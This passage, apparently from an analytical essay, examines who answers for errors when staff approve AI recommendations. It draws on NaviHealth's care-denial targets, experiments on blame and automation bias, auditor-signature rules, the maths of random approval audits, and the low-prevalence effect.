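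NaviHealth's case managers gathered the records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or a denial. A physician reviewer made the final decision. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers were expected in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection. The company narrowed this to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to the total across a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them.

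That leaves very little room for a patient who needs longer. A trade group for nursing homes described a patient whom the algorithm expected to leave after about 13 days, but whose prescription called for intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. For those 16 days to stay within 1%, a case manager's patients need 1,600 projected days in total. At 17 projected days each, that is 94 patients, unless some of the others leave early. At 3%, it is about 31 patients. One case manager told the reporters about a normal caseload of 27 patients and a recent one of 40.

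Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth said that it neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors made these decisions using Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that the company did not apply it to an individual patient's care. The documents are good evidence that the targets existed. The evidence of how managers enforced them comes largely from a few former employees, so it is less clear how common the pressure was.

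According to the encyclopedia article *nH Predict*, a class action over the software began in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). UnitedHealth called the suit unjustified.

It is hard to say who should have answered for these denials. Lynch told families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. But when case managers complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trained its physicians to read every document. If the supervisor was right, the physician who could extend a patient's stay did not know the case as well as the case managers, who could only recommend an extension.

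The physician's name on the denial would not have shown the patient's family who chose the 1% target, even though it would have been accurate and consistent with the company's account that medical directors make these decisions.

### Where people place the blame

Elish's argument rests on a handful of accidents. Nyilasy and colleagues tested where people place blame in experiments with 1,801 participants, some of whom judged a team as outside observers. In one study, 602 people read about a bank employee who had processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. The team had either falsified customers' financial information or assigned wrong file numbers. Participants used sliders to divide the responsibility, from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the employee's).

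The employee received about 65 points when the teammate was an AI, compared with 51 to 54 when it was a person. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Even for a filing mistake that made another team work some overtime, working with an AI raised the employee's share by 11 points.

Another study compared how people judged themselves with how they judged someone else. Its 601 participants imagined that either they or someone called Jo was on the lending team.

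| Who the participants judged | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 55.64 | 45.30 |
| Jo | 64.10 | 55.08 |

People with an AI teammate accepted slightly more than half the responsibility, but observers assigned almost two thirds to Jo, the human teammate. A reviewer who is ready to accept some blame may therefore find that her colleagues assign her more.

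This fits Elish's argument, but it doesn't show that the blame was excessive, because participants had no information about who had caused the error. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an equal split as the right answer in that case, but someone who thinks software can't bear moral responsibility would give the employee 100. The sliders also had only two ends, so participants couldn't assign responsibility to the manager, the bank or the company that built the AI, who might deserve most of it in a real case. An insurer that asks only whether the reviewer or the tool was at fault leaves out the same parties.

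In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people had up to seven seconds for each decision. Those whom the AI left with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, but they chose faster and were correct more often. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy, so restricting the options made the drone safer only when it left people no choice.

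The single-option group also gave lower ratings for their knowledge and their causal role in the outcome, which correspond to two of the conditions for responsibility. But ratings of the drone developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants who took less responsibility themselves did not seem to shift it to the developer.

Participants could not have prevented the crash at the end, however many buttons they had, yet those with two or more options still reported feeling more responsible in the questionnaire afterwards. People may judge their responsibility by how much choice they appear to have. An employer could exploit this by giving reviewers extra buttons that change nothing, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do so. The participants were online volunteers who presumably had little experience of flying drones, and nothing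 real was at stake, so experienced claims reviewers might be harder to fool.

### Matching names to authority

Removing the names would not fix misplaced blame, because it would bring back a system in which nobody in particular has to check. It would be better to make each named person answerable for what they control, and to name whoever set the workload and the targets as well. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for this, because it holds both the overseer and the organisation using the system responsible for a risk if both have causal power, epistemic access and self-control in relation to it.

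In the nursing-care case, the physician would be named for the medical judgement, and someone else for the 1% target and the reasons for it. Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth tightened its goals under Patrick Conway, who led the UnitedHealth division that oversaw it, but they had to rely on confidential documents for details of the targets. The insurer could record this information openly by showing on each claim record that week's quota and who set it. If Ana misses the invoice on her 80th claim of the day, an investigator would then see both her name and the name of the person who set her quota.

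The EDPS similarly advises organisations to allow enough time for review, and more when the decision calls for judgement. For example, it takes longer to decide whether a photograph shows a driving offence than to confirm that it shows a person driving. Organisations should also offer stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours, and reviewers must be able to override the system without fearing consequences from their employer.

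The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Polish employment offices, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser whose manager prohibited overrides had no real power to correct the algorithm, so it would be unfair to make her answer for its mistakes.

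Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper check. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but their goals conflicted with protecting claimants. Their power and understanding make it more reasonable to ask them why they approved a notice, but it would be a mistake to leave out the managers who set the targets.

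When something goes wrong, the EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis instead of looking for a scapegoat. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures didn't help. This is sound advice, but a determined investigator can find a systemic cause for almost anything, even when a reviewer had everything she needed and simply didn't look.

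The insurer can avoid both mistakes by checking the reviewer's circumstances before judging her conduct. For the burst-pipe claim, it would ask whether the invoice was in the file, whether she had five minutes to read it, and whether she could have rejected the denial without being punished. If all three were true, she should explain why she approved the denial. If the invoice was missing, the owner of the workflow should explain why, and if the reviewer had only one minute, the head of claims should. The head of claims should not run the inquiry, because she would be judging her own staffing decisions.

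## Does being named make people check AI output more carefully?

An insurer that puts Ana's name on the burst-pipe decision hopes she will read the plumber's invoice before deciding, because she expects to have to explain herself. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, mostly on people who judged evidence without a machine's help. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, changes nothing or makes bias worse, and found examples of all three.

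### When accountability improves thinking

In one of Tetlock's experiments, people read the evidence from a murder case. Readers tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict largely avoided this mistake, but people who learned it only after reading the evidence did not.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care more about how the person reached the judgement than about a particular result, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

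Most of this is difficult in a claims queue. Ana has known since her first day that her name goes on every decision, but the screen shows "deny, gradual damage" before she opens the file, so she forms an opinion before she sees any evidence. The problem is worse if she only learns from a complaint that someone wants her reasons. People who have committed to a decision tend to use the extra thought to defend it, and Ana would probably go back to the file looking for signs of gradual damage.

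When people know what their audience wants, the easiest way to satisfy it is to agree. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with real account, research and creative staff from several agencies. Some accountable managers emphasised the information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Everyone in a claims office knows the head of claims wants no backlog, and approving the tool's recommendation is the quickest way to avoid one. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the audience is seldom unknown in real workplaces. The insurer could come closer to an unknown audience by having someone outside the claims department ask the questions.

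What Ana has to explain also matters. If she answers only for decisions that turn out wrong, agreeing with the tool is the safe choice, because it is right 98% of the time and she can blame it when it isn't. Agreeing with the tool is no defence if she has to explain how she checked the claim. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour holding people accountable for how they decide, but also notes gaps in that research. In a claims office, an obvious risk is that Ana completes the required steps without checking the claim. For example, if the software records whether she opened page six, she can open it without reading it.

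Accountability can also backfire when people think the demand for reasons is illegitimate, for instance because they find it insulting or intrusive. The insurer's reviewers might well think so if they have one minute per claim and suspect that the company names them so that it has someone to blame.

Accountability can make people work harder without improving the result. People who expect to justify a judgement tend to use more of the available information, including irrelevant information. An accountable reviewer might read the invoice but also hold a rude covering letter against the customer. Hall (2015) lists more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the effects researchers have linked to accountability. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends phased field trials before anyone relies on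 it. An insurer could run a similar trial by naming reviewers in half its teams and comparing the results.

### Students and pilots with automated aids

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides the best experimental support for naming approvers. In a flight simulation with a fallible automated aid, students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable.

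What the students were accountable for matters. An insurer that puts a name on every claim but discusses only claims per hour at the monthly review is holding its reviewers accountable for speed. Nothing in this experiment suggests that accountability for speed would make them check more.

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts the benefit of accountability with the mixed effects of knowing about AI. In a study of clinical decision-support software, people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on the software more often than novices or experts did. A short training course could therefore make novice reviewers more likely to over-rely on the tool, because they would know enough to trust it but too little to question it.

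A smaller experiment by Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, also had an encouraging result. Fifty-two students searched images for enemies in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. However, errors in 40% of cases constantly remind people to check the aid, while the insurer's tool is wrong in only 2% of cases.

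The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But a reanalysis found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among both students and pilots.

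The researchers could not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, and they found the association between feeling accountable and checking only in an analysis they ran afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Pilots who had just flown well may also have been readier to say they had felt accountable for it. The association therefore does not establish that employers should aim for the feeling instead of the rule.

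Imposed accountability may have shown no effect because pilots already answer to an airline, a regulator and several hundred passengers, so an experimenter's questions add very little. If so, being named would make more difference to a new claims reviewer than to an experienced one who already takes the job seriously. Imposed accountability may also have had a modest effect that the study missed.

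Wilkins also doubts these experiments because the researcher was usually present as an authority figure. He had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no such figure present. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in their scores and in how many resources they shared with the partner, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. People rarely believe that nobody is recording anything, though, so the comparison may exaggerate what an interview would add in an ordinary job. Wilkins also notes that most accountability experiments are short and that nobody knows how long the effects last, which matters for the insurer's reviewers because each would put their name to about 20,000 claims a year.

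### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Many employers would start with something cheaper than an interview, such as an on-screen statement that the reviewer is responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (2023) tested almost exactly this on 93 people, most of them psychology students, who played the part of recruiters. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings: two applicants scored too high despite lacking an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the dashboard didn't recognise the applicant's degree. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

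One group received basic instructions. A second group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third group read instructions that cited the EU's data protection law, stated, "You are responsible for the selection decision," and said that participants would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
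|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible under the law (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions, and they did not choose better applicants. The result is disappointing for naming because the message met most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Participants saw it before they started, had no reason to know the questioner's views, expected questions about their reasoning, and were given a legal explanation for the questions.

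The warning about errors did increase checking on some measures. In the first job, the warned group used detailed pages significantly more, and in the second, they spent longer on applicants' conversations with a chatbot, the deepest level of the dashboard. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants either. They rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did, so an employer who relied on a survey would think the warning had improved decisions.

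There was little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. People who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better, with correlations from .34 to .49, so the extra checking might have improved choices on a harder task. The researchers also suggest that people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated whatever instructions they receive, which would limit the effect of any message. The same could be true in an office where reviewers already assume that management is watching.

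A warning is not a reliable remedy either. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its false instructions. But a specific warning at least gives a reviewer something to check. If Ana reads "This tool often mistakes sudden breaks for gradual damage", she knows to look for the plumber's invoice. She learns only that she will be in trouble for a mistake if she reads "You are responsible".

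### Paying people to think for themselves

Someone who skips a check may simply have decided that it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this into a model. A person can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and working it out costs her effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H, it pays her to accept the AI's answer whenever

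P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is the effort divided by what is at stake for her. When this term exceeds her advantage over the AI, she will accept the AI's answer even though her own would be more accurate. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the AI too much or misjudge anything.

This pull can be strong in the insurer's case. The tool is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and never rejects a correct recommendation is right 99.6% of the time, so her five-minute check raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. On this model, checking is worth her while only if being right rather than wrong matters to her at least as much as just over five hours of work (5 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 312 minutes). A customer with a flooded kitchen has far more than that at stake, but the reviewer decides whether to open the file.

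Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. They tested it on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved it themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had solved it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

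| | No bonus | Same bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed people's behaviour a great deal but barely changed their accuracy. The researchers report both one-point differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but these results deserve little weight because each group had 60 people and the effects were about a tenth of a standard deviation. The targeted bonus looked more useful on pictures that people classify better than the AI does, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. This bonus also increased mental load, and participants completed fewer pictures.

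Part of the problem was that people could claim to have solved a picture and then enter the AI's answer. With a bonus on every picture, 45.4% of answers came from people who chose to solve the picture and then gave the same answer as the AI, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. Some of these people must have reached the AI's answer on their own. But others admitted in their comments that they chose to "solve" pictures for the money when they would otherwise have accepted the AI's answer.

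An insurer could easily create the same problem by rewarding reviewers for recording their own view before seeing the tool's recommendation. If the recommendation was visible elsewhere on the screen, some reviewers would copy it, and their copied answers would be recorded as independent judgements.

### When rejecting takes more work than approving

This model includes only the effort of checking, but a reviewer who finds an error may also face extra work to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse-gas reports, each with a figure an AI had supposedly taken from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Only some workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

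People who had to type a correction missed more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong.

This would be hard for the insurer to notice. Most recommendations are right, so a rule that makes rejecting them tedious could prevent many mistaken rejections while letting more wrong denials through, and the total number of mistakes might even fall. The insurer would have to measure separately what share of wrong denials reviewers catch. Asking reviewers to give reasons for approving a recommendation too would even out the effort, although Beck and colleagues did not test that.

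Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. By contrast, participants in Holstein and colleagues' study earned a bonus for each correct answer, regardless of how others performed.

But participants may have lacked knowledge rather than effort. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. If Ana doesn't know what gradual water damage looks like, neither a bonus nor her name on the decision will help her recognise it.

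Participants' attitudes to AI made more difference than money. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey on their views of AI and automation. Those more favourable to AI tended to miss more errors, while those more sceptical were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. The insurer's choice of who approves claims could matter more than what it tells them about responsibility.

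### Auditors who sign their own names

Nobody seems to have run a long field experiment on naming the people who approve AI output. The closest substitute is financial auditing, where Britain and the United States each began naming individual auditors at a known date. An audit firm examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they are reliable. A senior person called the engagement partner leads the work, but for a long time the published opinion normally carried only the firm's name.

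For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, the UK's Companies Act 2006 has required the audit partner to sign in their own name on behalf of the firm. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found that after the change, auditors issued more qualified opinions, which warn readers of a problem with the accounts, and charged higher fees. Fewer companies reported profits that only just cleared a target, a common sign of manipulated figures. Abnormal accruals, the accounting adjustments in reported profit that a company's circumstances don't explain, also fell.

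All of this is consistent with partners becoming more careful and charging for the extra work. The Act also says that signing does not increase partners' civil liability, so if signing did change their behaviour, it was probably because they worried about their reputation rather than about being sued.

In the United States, by contrast, *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that disclosing the audit partner's name had improved audit quality or changed fees. For audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, firms have had to give the name to the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which publishes it in a searchable database. The study compared changes at affected companies with changes in several comparison groups over the same period.

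Differences between the two rules might explain the difference. A British partner signs a document that every shareholder can read, while an American partner's name goes on a separate form that investors have to look up. If signing works by making partners feel personally committed, or by reminding them that readers will see their signature, naming them on a separate form would have less effect.

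The effect of naming partners may also depend on how accountable they already were. By 2017, the regulator had been inspecting American partners' work for more than a decade, and their own firms knew who had led each audit. Investors learned something new from disclosure, but few partners gained a new reason to expect questions. But British auditors also faced inspections before 2008, so this can't be the whole explanation.

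The signature may have done very little in either country. The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when companies' profits collapsed and auditors had good reason to be cautious about whether their clients would survive. Comparing these companies with companies elsewhere solves this problem only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way. The American rule took effect in calmer conditions, which makes its result easier to interpret. Both studies also rely on indirect signs of audit quality, because researchers usually can't tell which audits missed something.

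Naming is more likely to influence an engagement partner than someone like Ana, who puts her name to 80 decisions a day. Partners sign a small number of opinions, after months of work by a team, and their careers depend on their reputations. If signing made no measurable difference to American partners, an insurer shouldn't expect much from having staff initial claims.

For a while there seemed to be evidence that signing could change behaviour by itself. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. One of its experiments used mileage reports from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The following year the research blog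 *Data Colada* published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the paper. There is therefore no good evidence that moving the signature box to the top of Ana's screen would work as a safeguard.

### What a name needs

Recording the name of the person who approved a claim lets the insurer ask her about it if something goes wrong. This is useful even if being named didn't change how she checked the claim. Whether it makes her check more carefully seems to depend on whether she expects to be asked.

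Holstein and colleagues' model shows why. Naming Ana can raise β, which measures how bad being wrong is for her, but only for errors that somebody discovers. Suppose she risks only an unpleasant inquiry after a wrong decision, and one wrong decision in 20 is discovered. A five-minute check was worthwhile if being wrong was as bad for her as just over five hours of work. The inquiry would now have to be 20 times as bad, equivalent to 104 hours of work, or more than two and a half weeks. If half of all wrong decisions were discovered, it would have to be only as bad as about ten and a half hours of work.

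Some people will check anyway. Someone who feels accountable, like the more careful pilots, feels bad about skipping a check even if nobody finds out. Reviewers may also already expect much of the blame, as people in the imaginary bank teams did when their teammate was an AI, so naming them may not change what they expect. To give other people a reason to check, the insurer would have to review some decisions that nobody has complained about. It could then ask Ana how she reached them and tell her what she missed. Expecting individual feedback was enough to restore checking in Cymek's pairs, but the insurer can only give feedback on errors it finds.

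Finding more errors is also fairer than making the inquiry more frightening. If the insurer finds only one error in 20, it has to punish one reviewer severely for something her colleagues did just as often, whereas if it finds half of them, a conversation and a correction may be enough.

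## How does a random audit of approvals work, and how large must it be?

If the insurer audits 5% of approvals, it rechecks about 20 of each reviewer's 400 weekly claims, or 200 across the team. This corrects few errors directly. If reviewers catch half of the tool's errors, the audit finds about two of the 40 they miss each week. An audit is useful mainly because reviewers know that someone may recheck any claim, and because the insurer learns how many errors are getting through.

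### The steps of an audit

Suppose Ana approves the tool's recommendation to deny the burst-pipe claim without reading the plumber's invoice. The software should decide whether to audit the claim only after she has approved the denial. If it chose beforehand, she could learn from a flag on the file or a colleague's remark which claims to read properly. The insurer can also hold its letters for a day, so that an auditor has time to correct a wrong denial before the customer hears about it.

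The auditor then reads the file without seeing Ana's verdict or the tool's recommendation. Cymek and Manzey found that people checked less when they could see a reliable partner's verdict, which is a good reason to hide both. An auditor who knows that the sample contains only approvals can infer that Ana agreed with the tool, so the insurer should mix in some recommendations that reviewers rejected. If nobody audits rejections, a reviewer can also stay out of trouble by rejecting anything that looks doubtful.

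Once the auditor has recorded a verdict and a reason, the software reveals that Ana denied a claim the auditor would have paid. Either of them could be wrong, and because reviewers' errors are rare, auditors' mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose an auditor wrongly disputes 1% of correct decisions. A reviewer who catches 80% of the tool's errors lets one error through in every 250 claims. In 260 audits over 13 weeks, she would face about one justified finding and two or three unjustified ones. A third person should therefore compare the two sets of reasons without knowing who wrote which, and Ana should have a chance to reply before anyone records an error against her.

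The insurer also needs to record audits that found no errors, since it can't calculate an error rate without them. For each error, it should record the cause, such as a skipped check, a missing page or an ambiguous policy. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *Human review* to write down their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerances. It also calls for independent reviewers and a way to re-examine past decisions if one reviewer turns out to be "rogue".

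The insurer then pays the customer, tells Ana what she missed, and looks for other burst-pipe claims with the same mistake. If Ana had what she needed to check the claim properly, the insurer might start by talking with her, then move to retraining or closer supervision if she keeps missing things.

### Choosing the claims

Reviewers should know what share of approvals the insurer audits (the audit rate), but should not be able to guess which claims the auditor will see. A random number generator keeps the selection unpredictable, whereas an auditor who picks by hand will probably favour short files or claims from Monday morning, and reviewers will notice the pattern.

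A fixed quota can also reveal when the week's audits are over. Suppose Ana gets exactly 20 audits a week and hears about each one as it happens. If the twentieth comes on Thursday afternoon, she knows that nobody will audit Friday's work. The insurer can prevent this by drawing the whole sample at the end of the week, or by giving every claim an independent 5% chance of being audited. With independent chances, the number of audits varies, usually between about 11 and 29 a week, and an audit in the morning doesn't change the chance of one in the afternoon.

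The insurer can audit large claims at a higher rate than small ones, because wrongly denying a claim for a house fire does far more harm than wrongly denying one for a phone screen. Suppose 400 of the week's 4,000 claims are large. With the same 200 audits, the insurer could audit 80 of the large claims (20%) and 120 of the other 3,600 (3.3%). It should still audit some small claims, because otherwise reviewers would soon learn which claims they could safely skip.

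Uneven sampling makes the raw results misleading. If auditors find four errors among the 80 large claims and one among the 120 others, the error rate in the audited sample is 2.5%. But each audited large claim represents five claims, and each of the others represents 30. The estimate for the whole week is 50 errors in 4,000 claims (4 × 5 + 1 × 30), or 1.25%.

### The chance of finding an error

Let q be the share of a reviewer's approvals that contain an error she did not catch. If an auditor examines n of them, chosen at random, and always recognises an error, the chance of finding at least one is

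1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This is the bystander formula again. The tool is wrong 2% of the time, so a reviewer who catches 20% of its errors has a q of about 1.6%, and one who catches 80% has a q of about 0.4%. At 20 audits a week, the results look like this:

| Reviewer's catch rate | q | At least one error found in a week | At least one found in 13 weeks | Three or more found in 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
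| 20% | 1.6% | 28% | 98% | 79% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 18% | 93% | 48% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 8% | 65% | 9% |

The audit will probably not catch the careless reviewer in any one week. Over a quarter it almost certainly will, but it will also find an error by about two thirds of careful reviewers. A rule that punishes reviewers for a single error would punish most of the insurer's best staff within a few months, and they would reasonably conclude that being careful doesn't protect them.

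A threshold of three errors separates careless reviewers from careful ones much better, although it still misses about a fifth of the careless reviewers and flags about one in eleven of the careful ones. The insurer could use it to decide whose work to examine more closely, but it is too crude a basis for dismissing anyone.

### Making a check worth the effort

An audit gives reviewers a reason to check only if skipping a check is likely enough to cost them something. Suppose that a proper check takes Ana five minutes and that she catches 80% of errors when she does it, but only 20% when she glances at the file. An *outcome audit*, which asks whether the approved decision was right, will expose a skipped check only if three things coincide. The tool must be wrong (2%), the proper check must be what would have caught the error (60%), and the auditor must draw that claim (5%). Checking pays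 for Ana if

a × e × g × F > c

where a is the audit rate, e is the tool's error rate, g is the gain in her catch rate from checking properly, F is the penalty for an error that the audit finds, and c is the cost of a check. Here a × e × g is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.0006, which means that a skipped check gets her into trouble about once in 1,670 claims. The penalty must therefore be as bad for her as 1,670 checks, or 139 hours of work. (The figure of 104 hours for a one-in-20 chance of discovery compared proper checking with catching nothing at all.)

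That penalty is nearly three and a half working weeks for one missed invoice, which few employers would or should impose. Raising the audit rate lowers the penalty needed, but even if the insurer audited every approval, the penalty would have to be worth 83 checks, or about seven hours. This is because the tool is usually right, so most skipped checks leave no wrong decision to find.

In a *process audit*, the auditor looks at whether the approver did the checks that the decision required, which avoids this problem because a skipped check is visible whether or not the tool was right. If auditing a claim always reveals that Ana skipped the check, the condition becomes a × F > c. At a 5% audit rate, the penalty only has to outweigh the time it takes to do 20 checks, which is an hour and 40 minutes. An awkward conversation and an afternoon of retraining might be enough.

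An auditor can't always tell whether Ana read page six, since she can open it without reading it. Comparing her written reason with the file tells the auditor more. If she denied the claim for gradual damage and her notes don't mention an invoice that describes a sudden break, she probably didn't read the invoice. She would also find it hard to bluff her way through a brief question on the same day, such as what the plumber thought had happened.

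Such an auditor will catch only a share d of skipped checks and will wrongly report a share f of proper ones, so the condition becomes a × (d − f) × F > c. If d is 60% and f is 10%, the necessary penalty doubles to the time taken by 40 checks, or three hours and 20 minutes. That is still a tiny fraction of what an outcome audit requires.

The insurer still needs outcome audits, because a process audit only shows whether people followed the procedure. If the procedure never mentioned invoices, all ten reviewers could pass every process audit while denying every burst-pipe claim. One auditor can do both audits in the same sitting by deciding the claim first and then looking at how Ana decided it.

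These calculations assume that Ana considers a one-in-1,670 chance of losing 139 hours exactly as bad as losing five minutes. Real people may dread a small risk or ignore it. The calculations also assume that she knows the audit rate, that the penalty always follows, and that skipping a check saves her the full five minutes. If she glances at the file for a minute, she saves only four, and the penalty needed under the outcome audit falls to 111 hours. Customers will also expose some errors, but mostly wrong denials, because few people report a payment they should not have received.

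The formula's most important omission is conscience. Its figures show what it would take to get a purely self-interested reviewer to check. Field studies are needed to learn how people actually respond to audits.

Comparing reviewers with one another offers the insurer only a limited way to save on audits. Economists and computer scientists call this method peer prediction, and it scores each person on how their reports relate to other people's. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), a theoretical analysis, examines how often an organisation must check reports against the truth to make honest effort worthwhile. It finds that under "very natural conditions", adding peer prediction to spot checks never lowers the necessary rate of checking and can raise it. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favourable to peer prediction and offers a way to measure how much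 spot checking a given scheme could replace. But each of the insurer's claims has only one reviewer, so the insurer would have to pay for a second to make any comparison. Agreement between reviewers also wouldn't show that they had checked the claims, because ten reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer who is trying hard may miss errors because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) described this problem in an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

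It also seems to affect experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. About 1% of the cases the 14 radiologists saw in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone expecting to see one.

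The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. But people presumably try harder when they think a real patient's health is at stake, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses.

How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of the mobile game *Airport Scanner* spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. The insurer's tool is wrong in 2% of cases overall, but its burst-pipe errors might occur in only one claim in a thousand. Reviewers could miss most of those errors even if they are good at catching lapsed policies.

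These studies are about searching images, which is a different task from reading a claims file. Still, Ana sees eight errors in 400 claims, a low rate by the standards of this research. A long run of correct recommendations very likely has some effect on her.

This limits what a penalty can do. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can reduce the low-prevalence effect. But according to the evidence reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), filming people as they searched, which presumably made them feel watched, improved their detection overall without narrowing the gap between rare and common targets. One recent explanation, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that people's attention drifts from the task when targets are rare. If that is right, a reviewer can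 sit in front of a file for five minutes, fully intending to check it, and still miss the invoice.

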